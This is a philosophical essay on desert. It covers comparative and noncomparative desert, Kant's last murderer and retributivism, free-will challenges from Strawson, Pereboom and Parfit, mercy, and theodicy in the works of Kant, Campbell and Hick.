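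Hurka would also leave the question open, though he leans toward unequal peaks. If we could give only one person exactly the happiness he deserves, either Nelson Mandela or someone slightly virtuous, Hurka thinks it would be better to choose Mandela, even considering desert alone. This is a natural judgment, but Mandela would also get more happiness, and it is hard to be sure we have ignored that. The problem matters in practice to anyone who wants to rank worlds overall, because to combine the value of desert with the value of welfare, we need to know that we are not counting some of the welfare twice.

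### When someone else has too much

So far we have considered only *noncomparative desert*, which means that what each person deserves doesn't depend on how anyone else is doing. Kagan thinks there is also *comparative desert*, which concerns how people fare relative to one another, given how deserving each is. In one of his examples, Bertha is much more virtuous than Alfred and has exactly what she deserves. Alfred has more than either of them deserves, and we cannot change that. If only noncomparative desert mattered, we should leave Bertha with what she has. But Alfred is better off than she is even though she is the better person, so there also seems to be a reason to give her more.

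Many philosophers have thought that happiness should be proportional to virtue, so that someone twice as virtuous should be twice as happy. Kagan rejects this as an account of comparative desert because of what it implies near and below zero. Suppose A deserves a happiness level of 20 and B deserves −10, but B is only at −5. To keep the proportion, A would have to be at 10, losing half the happiness she deserves because B suffers less than he deserves. The rule also fails when one person deserves nothing and has nothing, since any amount of happiness for the other person then satisfies it.

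Kagan's alternative is to equalize the loss of value. Each person should be the same vertical distance below the peak of their own mountain, and on the same side of it. Kagan calls this distance the "Y gap". Since B has too much, A should have too much as well. At the invented rates given earlier for the saint and the sinner, B's extra 5 units reduce value by 15 units. Each extra unit for A reduces value by only 1 unit, so she should have 15 extra units and end up at 35.

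Hurka calls the idea brilliantly original but shows that it can favor the virtuous to a surprising degree. Suppose one person deserves 10 units of happiness and has only 5, while another is five times as virtuous, deserves 50, and has a peak five times as high. If each missing unit lowers the value by the same amount for both, equal losses require the more virtuous person to have 45. She would then have 90 percent of what she deserves while the other person has half, whereas a proportional rule would give her 25 units, or half of what she deserves.

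Hurka also defends a more limited rule of proportion, which applies among the virtuous and among the vicious but doesn't compare a good person's happiness with a bad person's pain. He asks whether anyone really thinks we should proportion Mandela's happiness to the suffering of Idi Amin, the Ugandan dictator. Smilansky adds that proportion is central to how we think about self-defense, punishment and taxation, and that its problems with zero are a poor reason to give it up. These replies weaken Kagan's case against proportion, but Hurka's rule doesn't determine what A should have when B suffers less than deserved, and a theory of a perfectly just world should cover good and bad people living side by side.

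### Is there a duty to give people what they deserve?

If the right act is always the one with the best outcome, as Feldman assumed, a formula for the value of worlds also determines what we ought to do. Anyone who accepts *k* = 2 and could make B miserable without making anyone else worse off ought to do so. Many philosophers reject that assumption, including *deontologists*, who think an act can be wrong even if it would have the best results. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that it makes no sense to speak of the value of a whole world, but Feldman and Skow note that someone who agrees with her can still think we ought to give people what they deserve.

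Kagan (2022), in *Deontological Desert*, tries to work out what such a duty would require, although he is not a deontologist. He counts twelve possible duties. A duty may require us to help or only forbid us to make things worse. We may owe it to a particular person, or it may concern how good the outcome is. It may be about noncomparative desert, comparative desert or both.

The easiest case is someone who deserves 100 units of welfare and has 90. If we can give her the missing 10 without unreasonable sacrifice, we plausibly should. If we can give her only 8, we should do that, so the duty must be to bring people as close as we can to what they deserve.

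But suppose she has 110. Taking away 10 units would also give her exactly what she deserves, so the same duty seems to require it. Stranger still, if we owe her this duty, we would wrong her by leaving her alone. Kagan considers whether she could release us from the duty, as people can often give up a claim to help. But if people could always release others from such duties, wrongdoers could cancel their own punishments. The ban on harming innocent people might protect her instead, but only if it covers every kind of harm. If it covers only undeserved harm, it may not apply, because she does not deserve the extra 10 units.

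This is plausibly a case where it would be wrong to bring about the better outcome. We can think that her having 110 units is slightly worse with respect to desert than her having 100, and still think that nobody may take the extra away. Similarly, people who wish for a perfectly just world may be wishing for an outcome they would have no right to bring about.

Duties can also prevent improvements when we try to respect both kinds of desert. Kagan imagines that Ari and Becca each deserve 100 units, but Ari has 80 and Becca has 90. We cannot change Ari's welfare, but we can raise or lower Becca's by 10. Raising it would give her exactly what she deserves but leave Ari further behind her. Lowering it would make them equal but take her further from what she deserves. If we have duties not to make things worse in terms of either kind of desert, and these outweigh duties to help, both changes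 are forbidden. Someone concerned only with outcomes would weigh the gain against the loss and could well decide to help Becca. Kagan worries that in the real world, where few people have what they deserve and we cannot help everyone, deontologists might be forbidden to act almost all the time.

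## Kant's last murderer: is deserved suffering good?

Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, believed in a strict duty to give criminals what they deserve. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he imagined an island people who decide to dissolve their society and scatter across the world while one murderer remains in their prison. Kant held that they must execute him before they leave, "so that each has done to him what his deeds deserve". Otherwise, he added, "bloodguilt" would cling to the islanders as collaborators in a public violation of justice.

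Governments usually have other reasons to punish. Duindam explains in *How can punishment be justified?* that the main ones are to deter crime and to keep dangerous people away from potential victims. The islanders' laws are about to end, so executing the murderer cannot discourage anyone from breaking them. Kant doesn't say what would happen if they let the murderer go, and he might board a ship and kill someone elsewhere. So suppose they would leave him behind, alone and with plenty of food, and no ship would ever call at the island again. If they should still punish him, the only reason left seems to be that he deserves it. The bloodguilt is not a separate reason, because sparing him makes them collaborators in an injustice only if sparing him is unjust.

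The American legal philosopher Michael Moore made a similar case more realistic in "The Moral Worth of Retribution" (1987). He took a man convicted of rape and robbery and imagined that an accident had since removed his sexual desires and an inheritance had removed his need for money. The state could also pretend to punish him without anyone finding out. Someone who thinks the state should really punish him because he deserves it accepts *retributivism*, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer or be punished and that this is itself a reason to punish them.

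Because Kant's case is about death, people who oppose all executions can reject his conclusion and still believe that murderers deserve to suffer. Kant also insisted that the execution be free of mistreatment. A better test of deserved suffering is to suppose that the last ship sails in a month, and that the islanders can make the murderer's month harsh or comfortable without giving anything up. Would the harsh month make the world better?

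### Why retributivists would punish him

Kant argued that a court may never use a person merely as a means to other people's good, so it must find him punishable before it asks whether punishing him would be useful. This explains why a government may not jail an innocent man to calm an angry town. Steven Wu (2022), in his doctoral thesis *Desert*, notes that even philosophers who are ambivalent about desert have come to accept this principle, which he calls negative retributivism. But the principle only rules out punishing the innocent, so someone can accept it and still see no value in punishing the guilty islander.

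Kant also appealed to equality. He imagined a condemned man who agrees to undergo dangerous medical experiments on the condition that the state spares him if he survives. Kant thought a court should reject the offer with contempt, because justice that can be bought is no longer justice. Duindam takes Kant's idea to be that equally guilty people should receive equal punishments. He compares it to the complaint of a student who spent weeks on an essay and got the same grade as a classmate who spent an hour.

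Equality alone cannot show that the murderer's suffering would be good, though it may explain why it matters that he is the *last* one. The islanders presumably executed the others, so if they spared him, he would escape what the others suffered. But this is a point about comparative desert, and if the islanders had never executed anyone, sparing him would treat all murderers alike.

The bloodguilt doesn't help much either. It has embarrassed many of Kant's admirers, and Thomason, in *The Symbol of Justice*, tries to make sense of it by examining three other passages where Kant uses the word. She concludes that bloodguilt symbolizes how demanding justice feels to us, and especially the conviction that wickedness should be repaid with harm. This reading makes Kant seem less superstitious, but the conviction could be mistaken even though many people share it.

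In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant came closer to saying that deserved suffering is good. He described a man who enjoys tormenting peaceful people and finally gets a sound beating. Everyone approves of the beating, Kant wrote, and considers it good in itself even if nothing further comes of it. The man himself must admit that he deserved it (quoted in Nayfeld 2019, *Faut-il mériter de souffrir pour être puni ?*).

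Moore built an argument on that last thought. He knew that many people distrust retributive judgments because they seem to come from anger, envy or cruelty, as Friedrich Nietzsche had suggested. So he asked his readers to consider their own guilt. One of his examples was a student who killed his sleeping girlfriend with a hammer. Moore thought that if you had done this and were a decent person, you would feel overwhelming guilt and judge that you deserved severe punishment. Such guilt is a virtue in a murderer, so the judgment it leads to does not have the disreputable origin that Nietzsche suspected. And if you would deserve to suffer for such a crime, so does anyone else who commits it. Denying this would mean holding yourself to a standard of responsibility that you think other people can't meet.

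This is a good reply to the charge that retributivism is only a taste for revenge. Kant rejected revenge too, and thought people have a duty to be forgiving and must never punish out of hatred. But guilt is not a perfect guide, since people can feel guilty about accidents for which they are not responsible at all. Even when guilt is appropriate, it may not support as much as Moore needs. Wu describes a friend who reveals your embarrassing secret at a party to get a laugh and later feels ashamed and remorseful. He thinks she deserves that pain, and many people who dislike punishment might agree. Yet the pain of remorse comes from understanding what one has done, unlike the pain of a month of cold and hunger. So one can think the last murderer ought to feel terrible about his crime without thinking the islanders should make his cell cold.

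Retributivists also need to explain how adding pain to a world could improve it. One explanation uses G. E. Moore's principle of organic unities. In Wu's example, Bruce breaks Alfred's leg, which makes the world 10 units worse. Punishing Bruce causes him pain worth −5, but because he deserves it, the combination of crime and punishment has an extra value of 7. The world's total value therefore rises from −10 to −8, even though the punishment is bad for Bruce.

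Wu warns that the extra value must not be too large. With these numbers, if it were more than 15, a world with the crime and the punishment would be better than a world with neither, and we would have a reason to encourage crime. He is inclined to think that deserved punishment only makes a bad situation less bad, and that getting exactly what one deserves is not a positive good. On that view, the harsh month could still improve the islanders' world, but nobody should be glad that there was a murderer to punish.

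### Is anyone responsible enough to deserve suffering?

Everything so far has assumed that the murderer is responsible for his crime in a way that could make him deserve to suffer. The British philosopher Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody is ever responsible in that way. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When you act for a reason, you do what you do because of the way you are mentally, including your desires, values and character.
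2. So to be ultimately responsible for what you do, you must be ultimately responsible for the way you are, at least in certain crucial respects.
3. To be ultimately responsible for the way you are, you must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
4. But you could only make such a choice if you already had some preferences or values to guide it.
5. To be ultimately responsible for the choice, you must have chosen those earlier values too, guided by still earlier ones, and so on without end.
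6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything they do.

Suppose the murderer killed a rival out of jealousy. Perhaps he could have worked on his temper years before, but whether he tried, and how well he succeeded, depended on the person he already was. If we keep tracing the causes back, we reach a child who had no say in his genes or upbringing. Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but denies that they can do so in a way that makes them ultimately responsible for the result.

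The argument does not assume *determinism*, the view that earlier causes make every event inevitable. If some of the murderer's choices were partly random, he was not responsible for the randomness either. Strawson also considers the idea that each of us has a self, separate from our character, that makes the final decision. But that self would still decide as it does because of the way it is, and we would have to ask how it came to be that way.

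Strawson means the kind of responsibility that would make it at least intelligible to say that God could justly send some people to eternal torment and others to eternal bliss. He concludes that punishing or rewarding people for what they do is exactly as just as punishing or rewarding them for the color of their hair. Punishment may still be useful elsewhere, but it has no use on the island. If his argument works, it counts equally against deserved happiness, so Ann no more deserves her good fortune than the murderer deserves to die.

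*Compatibilists*, who think that people can be responsible even if determinism is true, reject the second step. On their view, a person is responsible for an action unless something like a threat, a hypnotic command or a kleptomaniac's compulsion made him do it. The murderer killed because he wanted to, so he is responsible, and we don't need to ask where his wants came from.

Older compatibilists expressed this by saying that the murderer could have done otherwise, meaning that he would have if he had chosen to. A counterexample that Nayfeld adapts from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows why this is too simple. A secret agent drugs a soldier, who then shoots a general. The soldier would have held his fire if he had wanted to, but the drug made it impossible for him to want to. Many compatibilists now ask whether a person could recognize reasons for acting differently and respond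 to them. If a murderer would have waited with a policeman watching, he plainly had some of this ability, whereas the drugged soldier may have had none.

Strawson grants that people can be responsible in the compatibilist's sense, but argues that this is not enough to make punishment ultimately just, because the murderer still acted from a character he did not ultimately choose. He thinks ordinary people already partly accept this, and reports that almost all the students he has discussed the argument with found it convincing.

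Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, answers that common sense supports both sides. Suppose two judges would each freely take a bribe, but because of how the courthouse assigns cases, only one receives an offer, and he takes it. Most of us blame him more than the other judge, although only luck separates them. We also praise someone who stops to help a beggar, even if a good upbringing made her kind. Yet we also feel that luck should not affect how much praise or blame people deserve. Strawson's second step relies on that feeling, and Hartman says Strawson gives no reason to trust it over our reactions to such cases. Hartman also thinks that requiring people to create themselves demands much more than anyone normally has in mind when holding others responsible.

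Hartman shows that the second step isn't obvious, which is a serious problem because the argument relies on its being obvious. But our judgments about blame may not apply to suffering for its own sake. It seems fair to think less of the corrupt judge, even though he was unlucky. It is harder to see why his pain would be good, given how easily the other judge could have been in his place. People who are unsure whether step 2 is true also have a reason for caution on the island. They may let a man escape deserved suffering if they spare him, but punishing him may hurt him for nothing.

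### Pereboom, Parfit and Scanlon

Other philosophers reach Strawson's conclusion about suffering without his regress argument. The American philosopher Derk Pereboom allows that people could deserve to suffer if they had the power to cause their decisions without being caused to do so, but he thinks we have no good evidence that anyone has this power.

Pereboom's best-known argument, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), concerns Professor Plum, who kills Ms. White for selfish reasons. In the first version, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain to produce the reasoning that leads him to kill her. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, strict training at home and in his community gave him the same outlook. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom specifies that Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions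 for responsibility in every version, since he acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons. Most people judge that Plum is not responsible in the first version. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any version and the next, and concludes that the ordinary Plum doesn't deserve blame or punishment either.

Some compatibilists, including Michael McKenna, reverse the argument. If an ordinary murderer is responsible and the versions don't differ in any way that matters, then the manipulated Plum is responsible too, however odd that sounds. The argument therefore challenges compatibilists without refuting them. It does show how much our judgments depend on whether we are thinking about the causes of someone's character.

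Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who wrote *On What Matters* (2011), believed "very strongly" that no one could ever deserve to suffer. Unlike Strawson, he accepted other kinds of desert. According to Nayfeld, Parfit thought people could deserve gratitude, praise and blame, and that some people are less happy than they deserve to be. He also thought an act can be wrong even if determinism is true, as long as we would have acted differently if we had chosen to. But he thought we could deserve to suffer only if we were responsible for our own characters, which he considered impossible.

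Parfit's combination of views is hard to defend. Nayfeld objects that if determinism rules out deserved suffering, it should also rule out deserved happiness and deserved blame. Blame usually hurts, so it is strange to say that someone deserves blame but not suffering. Parfit could answer that the hurt is a side effect, but he would still need to explain why one kind of desert requires so much more freedom than the other. Parfit also used an evolutionary argument like Joshua Greene's to discredit our desire to see wrongdoers suffer. But Nayfeld points out that Parfit had written in an earlier book that an evolutionary explanation does not show whether an attitude is justified.

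Another of Nayfeld's objections seems weaker. Parfit said that undeserved suffering is bad, and Nayfeld replies that if suffering can be undeserved, it must also be possible to deserve it. But nobody deserves to be a slave, and we can call a slave's condition undeserved without implying that anyone could deserve it.

Parfit still thought that a state could punish people fairly if it had warned them and the punishment deterred others. He said we should regret imprisoning criminals, much as we regret quarantining people with a dangerous infection. Smilansky (2016), in *Parfit on Free Will, Desert, and the Fairness of Punishment*, argues that Parfit cannot reject desert on these grounds and still call punishment fair. Whether or not Smilansky is right, Parfit would have no reason to punish the last murderer, since nobody would be deterred.

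In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejected as morally indefensible the idea that it is better for wrongdoers to suffer. His objection does not depend on free will. Even if the murderer had somehow created his own character from nothing, Scanlon could still see no good in his pain. He thinks wrongdoers deserve a change in other people's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he gives a central place to Feinberg's idea that people deserve attitudes first and treatment second. The islanders could fittingly refuse the murderer their trust and friendship. This might make him miserable, but the purpose would not be to make him suffer.

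If the murderer doesn't care what anyone thinks of him, he could have a pleasant month while the islanders shun him. Unlike retributivists, Scanlon can say that this murderer has received what he deserves, although it would be better if he understood why they shun him. People who share Scanlon's reaction have a reason to reject deserved suffering that would still hold even if someone completely refuted Strawson and Pereboom.

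### More and less deserving, but never deserving to suffer

Wu argues that one can coherently believe both that nobody deserves to suffer and that some people deserve more happiness than others. He doesn't hold this view himself. He feels confident, for example, that a career hitman could deserve to suffer. But he thinks the view has more in common with retributivism than either side usually admits.

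He changes Kagan's factory explosion so that one of the injured workers, Brett, deliberately left the gas on, hoping to put his colleague Alice in the hospital because she wouldn't date him. One dose of morphine would ease a person's pain and two would end it. If you have only one, both sides can agree that it should go to the innocent worker, as in Kagan's case. If you have two, some retributivists would give Alice both. People who believe that nobody deserves to suffer would insist that Brett get one, because they use desert only to decide who gets treated first.

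What would a perfectly just world look like on this view? Some invented numbers show how it would differ from a retributivist's:

| | Welfare deserved if some people deserve to suffer | Welfare deserved if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| A very good person | 20 | 20 |
| An ordinary person | 10 | 10 |
| A petty thief | 3 | 3 |
| A murderer | −10 | 0 |

The worlds differ only in the last row. The thief deserves some happiness in both because, as Wu notes, few retributivists think that mildly bad people deserve to suffer. Retributivists also think there is a limit to how much even the worst person deserves to suffer, so both sides set a lowest point but disagree about where it belongs. If the lowest point were zero, no one would be in hell or in pain, but good people would still be better off than bad ones. The murderer's life would be neither good nor bad for him. If he were as happy as the saint,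 he would have more than he deserved, and the world would not be perfectly just.

This world is easier to wish for than the retributivist's. If the thousand wrongdoers in the earlier example deserved zero instead of −10, giving them what they deserve would at least do no harm. However, a scale that stops at zero leaves little room to distinguish between very bad people. Someone who killed once and someone who killed a thousand times could both end up at zero. Defenders can place them at different points just above zero, but some people will think that gap is too small for the difference in their crimes.

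Whether someone can hold this position depends on why they reject deserved suffering. Wu sets the free-will problem aside, but people who rely on Strawson to reject deserved suffering cannot. If nobody is ultimately responsible for anything, the saint has no better claim to happiness than the murderer, and no way of distributing happiness is more deserved than any other. Someone who rejects deserved suffering because they find it cruel to want others to suffer can still rank some distributions as more deserved than others.

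### Pardoning the murderer

Kant would condemn the islanders if they believed the murderer deserved a harsh month but spared him out of mercy. Thomason cites Kant's story of a wise ruler who refuses to pardon a murderous duelist because the pardon would bring bloodguilt on his land. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant allowed a sovereign to pardon crimes against himself, but not his subjects' crimes against one another.

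The pardon leaves the murderer further from what he deserves but spares him pain, so whether it makes the world worse depends on how much desert matters compared with welfare. Wu says that most retributivists care about things besides desert and can therefore accept some mercy. He adds that mercy depends on desert, since there would be no reason to be merciful if nobody deserved punishment. If Strawson is right, the murderer does not deserve to suffer, so the islanders are not showing mercy when they spare him.

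Another reason philosophers have found mercy puzzling is that it looks like either a part of justice or a violation of it. Jeffrie Murphy raised this problem in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton. If a judge reduces a sentence because the offender was less to blame than he seemed, she is only being just. If she reduces it although he deserves all of it, she is failing to do justice, which is her job.

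Claudia Card had offered a way to reconcile them in "On Mercy" (1972). She proposed that we should show mercy when an offender has had such unusual misfortunes that punishment would make him suffer more, on the whole, than his basic character deserves. He must also be worse off in this respect than those who stand to benefit from punishing him. A sentence may therefore fit the crime and still be too much for someone whose life has already gone much worse than it should have. On her view, a person can deserve mercy but has no right to demand it.

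Wu's example of Delores fits this idea well. She grew up in poverty and deserves a welfare level of 5, but her level is −10. In a weak moment she smuggles drugs for a friend, and now deserves only −2. Prison would lower her to −12, even further from what she deserves, so Card's principle seems to favor mercy. Wu, however, finds it hard to believe that punishing Delores is inappropriate just because her life has gone badly, and he takes the example to show a practical limit of judging desert over a whole life. Someone who cares about people's lives going as they deserve should side with Card. The harsh month might similarly leave the last murderer worse off than he deserves if his life before the crime was wretched enough.

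But Card's principle explains only deserved mercy. It does not cover a pardon given out of pity to an offender who had every advantage and killed for money. Later writers such as John Tasioulas have argued that justice is not the only value at stake in punishment, and that concern for an offender's welfare or sincere repentance can be a reason to give him less than he deserves. This removes Murphy's puzzle if we accept that a judge may sometimes have good reason to do less than full justice. It also means the best outcome may not be the perfectly just one.

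### The workers in the vineyard

The same possibility arises with gifts. In the Gospel of Matthew (20:1–16), Jesus compares the kingdom of heaven to a landowner who hires workers for his vineyard early in the morning and promises them a denarius each, a normal day's wage. He hires more at about nine, noon, three and five o'clock. In the evening he pays everyone a denarius, beginning with those who came last. The workers who had been there all day complain that he has made the others equal to them. The landowner answers that he has done them no wrong, because he paid them what they agreed to, and asks whether he isn't free to do as he likes with his own money.

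If the first workers deserve a denarius for twelve hours' work, the last, who worked one hour, deserve a twelfth of a denarius but get a whole one. Nobody gets too little in noncomparative terms, so the first workers' complaint must be comparative, like that of the student whose careless classmate got the same grade. The complaint still has some force. Wu quotes Feinberg on an employer who pays all his workers more than the market rate but, for no good reason, pays some much more than others. Feinberg thought it natural for the rest to feel indignant.

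The landowner may have a better reason than Feinberg's employer. The last workers say they stood idle because nobody hired them, and they presumably needed to eat as much as the others. If willingness to work is what counts, they may even have deserved nearly a full wage. Even if they didn't, and he was simply generous, many people will think the outcome was better than if he had paid each worker by the hour. They must then accept that giving people exactly what they deserve is not always best, even when the alternative leaves some people with a comparative complaint.

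The landowner can be generous because the money is his. Kant applies a similar rule to pardons, allowing the sovereign to forgive only wrongs done to himself. It is less clear that the islanders are giving up anything of their own when they spare the murderer. The person he killed has the strongest claim against him and can no longer forgive him or refuse to. This objection would not apply if a thief's victim asked the court to let the thief go.

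## If virtue were always rewarded: would virtue and compassion survive?

In the Hebrew Bible's Book of Job, God praises Job as blameless and upright. Job is also very rich, with thousands of sheep and camels, and has ten children. Satan, who acts as a kind of prosecutor in God's court, asks whether Job fears God for nothing. He thinks Job's goodness proves little because God has protected him and made him prosper, and he predicts that Job will curse God if he loses everything. God lets Satan test this, and Job loses his animals, his children and his health.

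Satan's question applies to any world in which happiness always matches virtue. Ross assumed that his two worlds contained equal amounts of virtue. But if good people could always count on being happy, they might do good only for the happiness, and the world where the virtuous are happy would then contain less virtue than Ross supposed. Since he ranked virtue above pleasure, he would have considered this a serious loss.

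Satan could test Job only by making a good man suffer. Nobody could carry out that test in a perfectly just world, so it would be hard to know whether anyone there loved goodness for its own sake.

### Kant's puppet show

Kant took up a similar worry in section IX of the "Dialectic" in *The Critique of Practical Reason*. He believed that morality directs us toward the *highest good*, which is complete virtue joined with the happiness that virtue makes people worthy of. This is more than a perfectly just world, because a world of a thousand wrongdoers who all suffer as they deserve would be perfectly just but contain no virtue.

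Kant saw no reliable connection in nature between virtue and happiness. He concluded that the highest good, which combines the two, is possible only if our souls are immortal, which gives us endless time to improve, and if a God makes happiness match virtue. He also held that morality commands us to pursue the highest good, and that nobody can have a duty to pursue something impossible. So he thought we are entitled to have faith in God and immortality, although we can't know that either is real.

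Kant asked what would happen if we had knowledge of God instead of faith, so that "God and eternity with their awful majesty" stood constantly before our eyes. He thought people would obey the moral law, most of them from fear and a few from hope, but none from duty. Human life would become a puppet show in which "everything would gesticulate well" but the figures would be lifeless. This would be a disaster for Kant because he thought an action has moral worth only if the person does it because it is right. A witness who tells the truth only to avoid prison does what he should, but deserves no credit for it.

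Shaul (2024), in *Kant on the ‘Wise Adaptation’ of Our Cognitive Faculties*, reconstructs Kant's reasoning in thirteen premises. The part about reward and punishment runs roughly as follows:

1. If we knew that God exists and that our souls are immortal, we would know that God will reward our virtue and punish our vice.
2. Hope and fear would then always be enough to make us do what morality requires.
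3. So our desires, taken as a whole, would never conflict with our duty.
4. Without such a conflict, we would never need to develop our reason in order to resist our desires.
5. If we never needed to develop it, we never would.
6. Without developing it, we would always act from desire and never from duty.
7. If nobody ever acted from duty, no action would have moral worth, and nobody could become worthy of happiness.
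8. The highest good would then be impossible, because it requires people who are worthy of happiness.

According to Shaul, Kant's final conclusion is that our minds suit our moral task precisely because they cannot give us this knowledge.

If the argument works, a perfectly just world defeats its own purpose once everyone can see that it is just. People keep their promises and tell the truth, but none of them deserves happiness for it, so God has no virtue to reward. Jens Timmermann, one of the Kant scholars Shaul discusses, raises the possibility that someone might notice this and resolve to act from duty in order to earn the reward. Shaul answers for Kant that she would still be acting for the reward, just as a man would be if he tried to love his aunt unselfishly so that she would leave him her house.

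### Could anyone still act from duty?

The second premise is doubtful as it stands. Many people firmly believe that God punishes sin, and they sin anyway. Paytas (2019), in *Of Providence and Puppet Shows*, gives the example of the apostle Paul, who had little doubt that God existed but still found himself quite capable of sin. Timmermann replies on Kant's behalf that we care so much about our happiness as a whole that no passing temptation could overcome that concern. Shaul explains that, on this view, the fear of God's punishment would infinitely outweigh any immoral desire.

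But a perfectly just God would only make sure that someone who told a small lie ended up somewhat less happy than if she had told the truth, rather than punish her infinitely. People often ignore harms of that size. Smokers, for example, keep smoking even though they know cigarettes are bad for them.

Eric Watkins, another Kant scholar, attacks the fifth and sixth premises. He argues that we might develop our reason even if we didn't need to. Children at first behave well because of rewards and threats, and many grow into adults who do what is right because it is right. Kant himself described moral education this way. He compared the early rewards and threats to "leading-strings", the straps that once held up toddlers who were learning to walk, and said that teachers should then present duty by itself. Watkins adds that Kant thought we are always free to act from duty, whatever we want and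 however badly we have lived, because if we ought to do something, we can.

Paytas and Timmermann answer that we can act from duty only after we have come to respect it, and that this respect begins with an experience of conflict. They rely on Kant's story about a man who claims he cannot resist his lust. Kant asks whether the man would give in if he knew he would be hanged immediately afterward. He would control himself, because he wants to live even more. Then a prince threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an innocent man. He may not be sure what he would do, but he has to admit that he *could* refuse. Kant thinks the man discovers from this that he is free to act against even his strongest desire.

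Now suppose the man had always known that God rewards honesty and punishes false witnesses. Refusing the prince would be prudent, since he would lose some years of life and gain much more afterward. He would never discover that he could put duty before his own happiness. For all he could tell, he would just be an unusually clever animal that gives up small satisfactions for larger ones. Paytas claims only that such people could never see doing right as a real sacrifice. His claim allows that they might still do wrong, so devout sinners are no objection to it.

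Shaul doubts that people need to go through the conflict themselves. Perhaps they could imagine it instead. Kant recommends telling a ten-year-old boy about an honest man who refuses to join in slandering Anne Boleyn, the wife whom Henry VIII of England had accused. Powerful people first offer the man gifts and high rank. When he refuses, his friends desert him, his relatives threaten to disinherit him, the king threatens his freedom and his life, and his own family, facing poverty, begs him to give in. He still refuses. Kant writes that virtue is worth so much in this story "only because it costs so much", and he expects the boy to pass from approval to veneration and to wish he could be such a man.

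A boy who knew about God's rewards could hear the same story, but he would have to pretend that the man gets nothing for his honesty. Paytas and Timmermann could reply that the story would mean little to a boy who had never felt such a conflict. Shaul leaves this question open, because Kant often writes as if merely thinking of the moral law were enough to awaken respect for it.

Kant therefore hasn't shown that nobody in the puppet show could act from duty. It seems safer to conclude that virtue might survive in a visibly just world, but that only God would know who had it. Suppose Ann finds a wallet with $500 in it and returns it, knowing that God will reward her. She may have returned it because it belonged to someone else, and she might have done so even if she expected no reward. But her neighbors can't tell, and she may not be able to tell either.

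### A world where only the wicked suffer

In *Theism and the Problem of Evil*, one of the Gifford Lectures on religion that he gave in the 1950s, the Scottish philosopher C. A. Campbell asked whether suffering counts against belief in a good and all-powerful God. Only undeserved suffering troubled him, but he denied that a world is worse simply because it contains some. He imagined a world where people could suffer only by acting wickedly, and argued that they could not develop the highest virtues there, because we most admire people who do their duty when it brings them great suffering or the risk of it.

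Kant's honest man would be an ordinary witness in that world. The king could send him to prison, but he would not suffer there, and his family could go hungry only if they deserved it. Campbell's complaint is that the man has nothing to fear, not that a reward would corrupt his motives, since there need not be any reward.

Some sacrifices would remain. A woman could still give up a holiday to help a friend move house, because missing a pleasure need not involve suffering. A perfectly just world would remove even this sacrifice, because she would eventually receive all the happiness she deserves, including any she deserves for helping.

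Campbell's world would also be hard to predict. John Hick (1963), in *The Problem of Evil*, imagined a world without any harm, in which a murderer's knife turns to paper and a falling mountain climber floats to the ground. Nobody could study nature there, because it would have no stable laws. A world with only deserved suffering would be even less predictable, because the knife would have to turn to paper for an innocent victim but stay sharp for a guilty one. Nobody could say whether a stove would burn a visitor without knowing what kind of person he was, although people would soon learn about each other's character from who got burned.

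Hick thought courage would have no point in a world without danger, and that people there could not even form the idea of kindness. In Campbell's world, a good woman could walk calmly into a burning house to fetch a child, but it would take no courage, and the child would be safe in the flames without her help.

That doesn't seem to be a reason to prefer danger. We value brave firefighters, but we don't set fires to produce them, and a town that made all its houses fireproof would have no reason to regret it. Campbell and Hick need to say that some virtues are worth the dangers they require. Hick says something like this in his later work, where, according to *Soul-making and social progress* (Hemmingsen, 2019), he holds that goodness built up through hard choices is worth more in itself than goodness someone was created with. Hick admits that he cannot prove this and can only hope that others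 find it as compelling as he does. Many people probably do admire a man who has conquered his cruelty more than one who never felt any, but this shows at most that struggle adds something to virtue, not how much suffering that addition is worth.

### Helping people who deserve to suffer

In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), Hick doubted that people could feel compassion in a world where only the wicked suffer, even though that world would still contain suffering. Berel Dov Lerner's *Interfering with divinely imposed suffering* (2000) reports Hick's claim that people would have no opportunity for deeply compassionate acts if God imposed all suffering either as a just punishment or for the sufferer's own spiritual growth. The sufferer would be getting either what he deserves or what is good for him, so it is hard to see why anyone should hurry to help him.

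Hick is too pessimistic about whether compassion would survive as a feeling. Parents visit guilty sons in prison and grieve for them without thinking the sentence unjust. Hurka describes a mixture of satisfaction and pain at a deserved punishment, which also leaves room for compassion. The harder question is how a compassionate person should act in such a world.

Suppose Victor deserves a welfare level of −10 and has exactly that. A stranger could give him a medicine that would raise him to −4, which is 6 units above what he deserves. Under the formula that subtracts *k* units of value for each unit of mismatch, his life has a value of −10 without the medicine and −4 − 6*k* with it. If *k* is 0.5, the medicine raises the value to −7. If *k* is 2, the medicine lowers the value to −16. So people who care more about desert than about welfare must say that the stranger makes the world worse by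 easing Victor's pain. In a perfectly just world, she would face this problem with every sick person she met.

The stranger's help is harmful if it undoes justice, but it is mostly futile if God or a law of nature *guarantees* that everyone gets exactly what they deserve. Victor will then end up at −10 whatever she does, so if she relieves his pain today, he will suffer as much on some other day. Her kindness can do him lasting good only if it makes him a better man and so changes what he deserves.

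An old rabbinic story, translated in Posen Library's *Jews as Servants or Sons of God*, deals with the same difficulty. Turnus Rufus, a Roman governor of Judea, asks Rabbi Akiva why God doesn't support the poor if he loves them. Akiva answers that God wants to save us from punishment after death through the charity we give them. The governor replies that people who give charity deserve to be punished for it, because a king who angrily locked up a servant and ordered that nobody feed him would be angry with anyone who did. Akiva responds that if the prisoner were the king's son, the king would be grateful to the person who fed him.

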